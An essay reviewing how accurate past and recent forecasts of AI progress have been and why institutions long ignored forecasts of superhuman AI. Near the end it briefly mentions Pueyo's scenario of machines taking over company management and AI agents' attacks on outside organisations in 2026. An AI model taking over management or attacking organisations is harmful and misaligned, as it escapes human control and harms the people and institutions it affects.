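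Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* describes the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge it. They took a spreadsheet column to mean "expert", but it apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

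Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they appear to differ, and AGI researchers gave the earliest dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. Published dates will therefore tend to be earlier than the dates the whole field would give.

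Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that comes due must fail, even if the forecaster's methods are sound, so the lack of successes does not by itself show that the methods were bad.

The sample is narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts in a version of the collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. The collection even included Darrach's article. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five cases in depth and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. The early record is stronger evidence for that conclusion than for any rule for correcting a forecast's date.

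### Panels of judges

Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions about particular years for other people to score them in bulk. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later. Nine volunteers recruited online assessed 172 of the book's statements about 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order so that the same ones would not always come last and go unread.

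A larger group judged 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

These results were considerably worse than those for 2009. Many of the failed predictions involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that the caller seems to be in the room. One mistaken belief about virtual reality could make a dozen predictions false, so the 105 items are not independent tests. The poor score is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's timing in general, but it is weaker evidence against his 2029 date for human-level AI, which depends on different technology.

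In his own review, Kurzweil rated his predictions much more favourably, counting 78 per cent as fully right and 3 per cent as wrong. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that one reason for such gaps is that generous judges call vague predictions basically true, while strict judges don't.

Richard Albright used a more formal method to assess Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. Eight judges who had worked in a range of scientific fields rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant that the innovation had appeared, and a 3 meant that it had not yet appeared. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. A forecast rated 1 by four judges and 3 by the other four would therefore count as accurate, although half the panel thought it had not yet come true.

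About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked whether trends such as Moore's law had made computing easier to predict than other fields.

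Muehlhauser examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of roughly 17 to 83 per cent. This implies that the 100 innovations on their main list had chances above 83 per cent, but fewer than half came true. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, although they were good at choosing which field would advance.

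*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Expertise in the technology being predicted made no difference to accuracy, and general technical knowledge made little difference.

### Can anyone test forecasts beyond ten years?

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but concluded that he could learn little from the historical record. Many forecasts are too imprecise to score, such as Gordon and Helmer's 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, since a chess computer might or might not count. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is specific enough to score.

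Precise forecasts can be hard to score for other reasons. The statistics needed to check them may no longer exist. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Getting 50 predictions out of 100 right would be a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence in each, but a terrible one for someone who claimed 90 per cent. Most old studies also did not compare their forecasts with those of a simple method, which would have shown how hard the questions were.

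Muehlhauser also found that even the people behind the most prominent long-range studies, who had little to lose by being wrong, had apparently never checked how their forecasts turned out.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had meanwhile collected forecasts that avoided most of these faults. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. So 25-year forecasts can be tested, and specialist knowledge sometimes improves them. However, these forecasts concerned familiar kinds of events that change slowly, whereas superhuman AI is unfamiliar and, if Good was right, would develop quickly.

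On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began reviewing them yearly in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He judges the predictions himself, but readers can check his verdicts against the original wording.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 1963 Shannon warned of the opposite error to Simon's. He wrote that people tend to extend the present in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so predictions are often far too conservative.

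Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI's abilities. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted the best scores AI would reach on three benchmarks by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had put the chances of the scores AI reached at roughly 21 to 44 per cent, and the superforecasters had put them at 7 to 20 per cent. The experts had also given AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

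Across all the tournament's subjects, individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits both rules, but assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmark results very badly.

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could include his own forecasts.

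| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 per cent success, end of 2026 | Most panelists: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

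Todd's two benchmark forecasts were much too low, although he had expected faster progress than most of the panel. He blames two mistakes. He often chose a figure halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, because he did not know whether the faster trend would last. He also underrated small gains in low scores. If a model's score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20, but it looks trivial on a chart.

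In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

That rule is generous, since it allows an event to take three times as long as predicted. Todd also devised it after seeing the results, which came from a period when progress sped up and anyone who habitually predicts rapid change would do well. The same habit would have put Simon near the top of a ranking for 1957 and near the bottom by 1980. A fairer test would use predictions that are still open. In January 2026, for example, Dario Amodei said AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish (Observer, 2026).

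Some recent forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for two other tests were also fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. Because the errors have varied, moving every predicted date earlier by a fixed amount would not reliably correct them.

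### The mathematics forecast

The largest apparent miss is on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, for which AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054. Any of the Millennium Prize problems would count, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI says an unreleased model solved one of them in September 2026, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

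The proof still awaits validation, which Todd expects could take several years. The institute's rules require that a solution be published and then gain mathematicians' acceptance over at least two years. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. The Next Web reported that many came with proofs a computer can check, and that OpenAI said the others could contain errors.

If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Otherwise the forecast remains open, though some of the other results might still qualify as major. Todd had given such an event a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

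Researchers may have been wrong to treat a famous problem as a measure of general intelligence. Simon's generation treated chess this way, and its forecasts for other abilities were too early. Similarly, a machine that proves theorems may be further from doing other work than people would expect from its proofs.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has compared its scenario *AI 2027* with events twice. In February 2026 it judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

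The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 70 per cent of its pace, the same events would take 47 months and end in March 2029, and at 90 per cent they would end in May 2028. These dates only illustrate what the grade means, since the ratio may not stay constant in a scenario whose main claim is that progress accelerates.

For a scenario that many readers found extreme, this is a good result so far. But its authors chose the measures and did the grading, and progress has been faster on some measures than on others. They had expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. The deadline for the scenario's most important prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, has not yet passed. A forecaster can be nearly right about the developments leading up to such an event and still be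 wrong about the event. Von Foerster's curve, for example, matched world population for decades before it failed.

### Benchmarks and the economy

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have fared differently from forecasts of its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or total employment by now, and they have been right. But most panelists slightly underestimated AI's use at work. They expected it to assist with 4 per cent of tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

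Being right about GDP is less impressive than being right about benchmarks, because a forecast of no change would have done just as well. The GDP result still counts against anyone who expected high benchmark scores to transform the economy at once. *Time* made a similar mistake in 1966, when it predicted that only 10 per cent of the population would work by 2000. Computers spread through business much as Kahn and Wiener had predicted, but most adults still worked in 2000. Wise found that forecasts from before 1940 were also significantly less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself.

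National totals can also hide changes that affect a small group. Observer criticised *AI 2027* for placing economic disruption at the end of 2026, arguing that entry-level workers were already feeling it. It cited unemployment of 5.7 per cent among recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4 per cent overall. Those figures do not show how much of the difference AI caused.

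## Why institutions kept their distance, and why some stopped

Past failures gave institutions one reason to ignore forecasts of superhuman AI, and historians and sociologists have suggested several others. Their studies provide evidence about the forecasters, including their assumptions and audiences, but don't show whether the forecasts are true, because people can believe a correct forecast for bad reasons or reject it for respectable ones.

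### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the people who argue about AI's future into two camps. "Transformationalists" think AGI is coming and will profoundly change society, and "skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| Position | Belief | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | The transformation is inevitable | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman |
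| Weak transformationalist | It is likely, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasting is worth attempting, but transformationalists use the wrong models | Modis |
| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

Bostrom and Modis both try to forecast the future, though they disagree about it. Acemoglu limited his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

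Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions they think science cannot settle. One is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether people would recognise it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that a machine cannot truly understand anything. The question matters less for forecasting than Fisher and Severini suggest, because most recent forecasts define advanced AI by what it can do. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would meet AI Impacts' definition even if it understood nothing.

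Another question is how much of the past to base predictions on. Kurzweil and Modis start with the early universe, while economists usually study a few decades. The choice partly determines the forecast, since growth in world output has accelerated over ten thousand years, but productivity growth in most industrial countries has slowed over the past few decades.

The last question is what path technology will take. Fisher and Severini say it depends on the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles in one field that hold up progress in others. Growth speeds up towards a singularity if innovations outpace bottlenecks, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if bottlenecks outpace innovations. This is a broader version of the dispute about returns to research effort.

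The disagreement is less philosophical than Fisher and Severini claim, at least for the next few years. Since they wrote in January 2025, researchers have begun to measure part of what is in dispute. METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic is uncertain, but it doesn't depend on a philosophy of history.

### Do surveys pass on singularity beliefs?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for expecting a singularity soon and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini think the surveys hid the influence of those arguments but didn't remove it, because many of the experts probably already held singularity beliefs. They infer this from Müller and Bostrom's sample, which came largely from conferences the survey's organisers had helped run, but don't test the inference.

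Other surveys offer a rough test of whether singularity beliefs produced the early dates. If they did, researchers outside those circles should give much later ones. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date only ten years later. AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group in 2016 and used a stricter definition. Its respondents still gave machines an even chance of meeting that definition by 2061, although half of them thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. In Michie's survey, a decade before Vinge wrote about the singularity, 59 per cent of researchers expected adult-level machines within 50 years.

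Researchers can therefore expect human-level machines within decades without believing in a singularity, although Müller and Bostrom probably got a somewhat earlier date by surveying conference audiences. The 69-year gap between answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations suggests that survey questions may still contain assumptions of their own. A better test would be to ask respondents how they arrived at their dates, then compare those who extrapolated a trend with those who did not.

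### Explanations for the distance

In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of AI researchers in academia and industry were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. The reasons for their scepticism are harder to document.

Earlier failures probably made AI researchers more cautious, since most avoided giving dates after the optimism of the 1960s. Futurists lost credibility too. In *Intellectuals Melancholia*, a review of the historian Jenny Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018), Beckert (2021) writes that futurology peaked in the 1960s and early 1970s and has lost any academic credibility since the 1980s. But Kahn and Wiener had already left superhuman machines out of their standard world in 1967, when optimism about AI was high and most of the famous predictions had not yet failed.

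Officials may also ignore events that seem too distant to affect their decisions. The White House committee of 2016 said that general AI was at least decades away and should therefore have little influence on current policy. However, some officials left the subject out even when they looked far ahead. The 2014 edition of Britain's *Global Strategic Trends*, for example, looked as far as 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicted the singularity.

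Eden, who ran a think tank on the subject, says institutions kept their distance because people associated it with films, cults and religion. Newspapers illustrated articles about AI risk with the robot from *The Terminator*, and critics mocked the singularity as the "rapture of the nerds". An American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites. Eden replies that serious writers on the risk mostly fear machines that are indifferent to people, not machines that hate them, so refuting the plot of a film doesn't answer their argument.

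Eden's explanation has exceptions too. Vinge wrote science fiction, yet he presented his forecast at a NASA symposium, and *Theologies of Information* (Wiley, 2017) describes Kurzweil as an adviser to the US military. Science fiction did not always put futurists off either. Beckert reports that in the 1980s many of them took up visions of civilisations in space.

### One future or many

Futurists also objected on principle. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) describes a split in the field after the Second World War. Forecasters, especially at RAND, treated the future as something science could discover. Olaf Helmer, who ran the 1964 Delphi study with Theodore Gordon, hoped to deal with social and political problems as confidently as physicists deal with theirs. The forecasters' critics thought people created the future by imagining and choosing it.

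Several of these critics had lived through the Nazi takeover of Europe, including the journalist Robert Jungk and the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim, who coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s. They wanted the future to be a source of hope again. They objected that the Delphi study had asked experts how likely a nuclear war was without regard to whether anyone wanted one. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel added that there are no facts about the future, because facts can come only from what has already happened.

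The critics' approach became known as futures studies, and the plural was deliberate. At a 1972 conference in Bucharest, where futurists founded the World Futures Studies Federation, a representative of Romania's ruling party objected to the "s" in "futures" because communist doctrine allowed only one future.

Andersson does not discuss the singularity, but her history helps explain why someone like Slaughter would reject it. A futurist who believes that people choose among many futures will object to the claim that a particular one is coming in 2045. But a futurist can hold that belief and still take superhuman AI seriously. The Millennium Project also works with several scenarios, and it has planned for AGI in detail. RAND's forecasters were willing to give a single date, yet they dropped their question about superhuman machines.

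### Separate institutes

People who took superhuman AI seriously also founded their own organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. This may have let other institutions leave the subject to these groups. Fisher and Severini observe that writers on long-term technological change developed methods and terms, such as "accelerating change", that most academics don't use. They partly blame the academics, who dismissed the subject and so deprived it of the discipline of academic debate.

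The separate institutes may have been partly a result of the neglect, though some belonged to Oxford and Cambridge and so were not entirely separate. Eric Horvitz did not need such an institute because he could raise the question through AAAI.

Only the explanation about distant dates is supported by an institution's own written reasoning, and that covers a single committee. The others are inferred from what people published or left out. Archives might help, but Andersson found that many were closed or unexplored. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had closed Daniel Bell's records indefinitely, so historians could not use them to check whether his Commission on the Year 2000 had discussed thinking machines and decided to leave them out.

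### The religious reading

Some scholars think the singularity is a religious idea in technical language. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compares popular books on AI and robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He finds that in both, people feel out of place in the world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so they can live in it. In the AI version, people leave their bodies by copying their minds into machines, and become immortal because the copies can be copied again.

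The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible school, lost her faith and later became absorbed in Kurzweil's work. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, she says his account of the future closely resembled her former Christian beliefs, including the resurrection of the dead. She describes his hope of recreating his father from the records his father left. The Marginalian (2023) quotes her conclusion that her interest came from a "sublimated longing for the religious promises I'd abandoned".

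The singularity may also have a direct historical link to religion. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted that human minds would unite and then merge with God at an "Omega Point". An essay on the Oxford Martin School's website calls this an obvious precursor of Kurzweil's singularity. It adds that the biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Teilhard's who popularised the word "transhumanism", developed many of the same ideas without the religion.

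The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the singularity movement "science fiction as social movement". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) uses Geraci's work to interpret more recent promises that technology will free people from the limits of body and mind.

The comparison with the Book of Revelation fits Kurzweil well. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." It fits Good's argument much less, because Good did not promise immortality and based his conclusion on a claim about machine design. It fits the estimates of Chan and colleagues even less, because they concern returns to research.

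A forecast could closely resemble a religious belief and still be true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began in a very small, dense state. Some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers accepted it because their observations supported it.

The religious reading is more useful as a warning about motives, and one version of it can be tested. If forecasters were mainly hoping to escape death, they should tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. Particular forecasters may still have religious motives, but this finding counts against the idea that a wish for immortality explains the dates in general.

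### Interests and self-fulfilling forecasts

Other critics ask who benefits from the forecasts. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects that some heads of AI companies warn of danger because regulation would protect them from new competitors. By contrast, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that techno-optimism and the transhumanism it supports rest on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

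Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes a different ideological criticism. He argues that writers on superintelligence treat the danger as a technical problem of giving machines the right goals, and don't question the economic system in which companies build them. He imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem and that governments hardly regulate markets. In this scenario, competition favours firms that reinvest nearly everything and pay as little as possible in wages, dividends and taxes. Machines take over management, and eventually even the owners of capital may lose out. Pueyo rejects the forecasters' politics but takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

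The most serious charge is that forecasts of superhuman AI help bring it about. In 1969, Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung warned of "self-fulfilling predictions". In a passage Andersson reproduces, they estimated that governments, armed forces and large corporations had commissioned at least four-fifths of futures research. They feared that whoever defined the future would gain power over the present. Beckert sees the same danger in Silicon Valley, where visions of AI affect decisions whether or not they come true.

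Fisher and Severini explain how AGI might arrive largely because governments and companies believed it would. If they believe that AGI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain a huge advantage, they will race to build it. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. The United States built one out of fear that Germany would do so first, although the German project never came close.

Belief can attract money and talent, but it cannot make an impossible machine work. Pueyo mentions the European Commission's Human Brain Project, a billion-euro effort to simulate a complete human brain as early as 2023, which ended that year without doing so. Forecasts can also lead people to prevent what was predicted, as the warnings about computer failures in 2000 did. A forecast may start a race or a campaign for restraint, depending on what its audience fears most.

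Many of the people who give early dates want AI development to slow down, which makes it hard to dismiss their forecasts as advertising. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI products, published its November 2026 dates partly to argue for a pause. Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to interpret because rules that held back every company might protect Anthropic's position. Andreessen suspects this kind of motive, but he invests in AI and could lose money from the same rules.

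A forecaster who says superhuman AI is a year away and asks everyone to stop may instead encourage a race by persuading a government that it has a year to get there first.

### What changed after 2022

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let officials see what AI could do. The best evidence that it changed minds comes from researchers, whose median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Governments also became much more active in 2023, but a few had taken an interest before ChatGPT's release. Britain's AI strategy and the American *Global Trends* report both mentioned the risks of very advanced AI in 2021.

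Warnings from leading scientists are more directly documented. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The statement gave no date and did not mention superintelligence, so people could agree with it without accepting any particular forecast.

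Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed measures for governing AI internationally. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that alarm bells about generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". He also said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". His wording was slightly stronger than the statement, which listed the two risks together without saying they were equally large. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the signatories' view as that of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided.

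Famous names seem not to have been enough to persuade institutions. In 2014, as Eden recalls, Hawking and several other scientists warned that AI could be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, yet the White House committee was unpersuaded two years later. When officials heard a similar warning in 2023, they could try the technology themselves. Guterres mentioned both the new technology and its developers' fears, so his remarks don't show which influenced him more.

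Many policymakers remained unconvinced. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treated AGI as a science-fiction dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big technology companies pursued it as a serious goal.

Rivalry between countries led other institutions to take up the subject. In November 2024, the commission that advises Congress on competition with China recommended that the United States race to AGI. Its recommendation illustrates the effect Fisher and Severini describe, since it treated AGI as a prize that one country would win.

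AI agents' attacks on outside organisations in 2026 gave governments something to respond to that did not depend on a forecast. The clearest response is the American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents, because it deals with the kind of event that had just happened. The main evidence that the White House accord was also a response to the attacks is its timing. But company leaders had called for a slower pace that September, so either the attacks or those calls could have prompted it.
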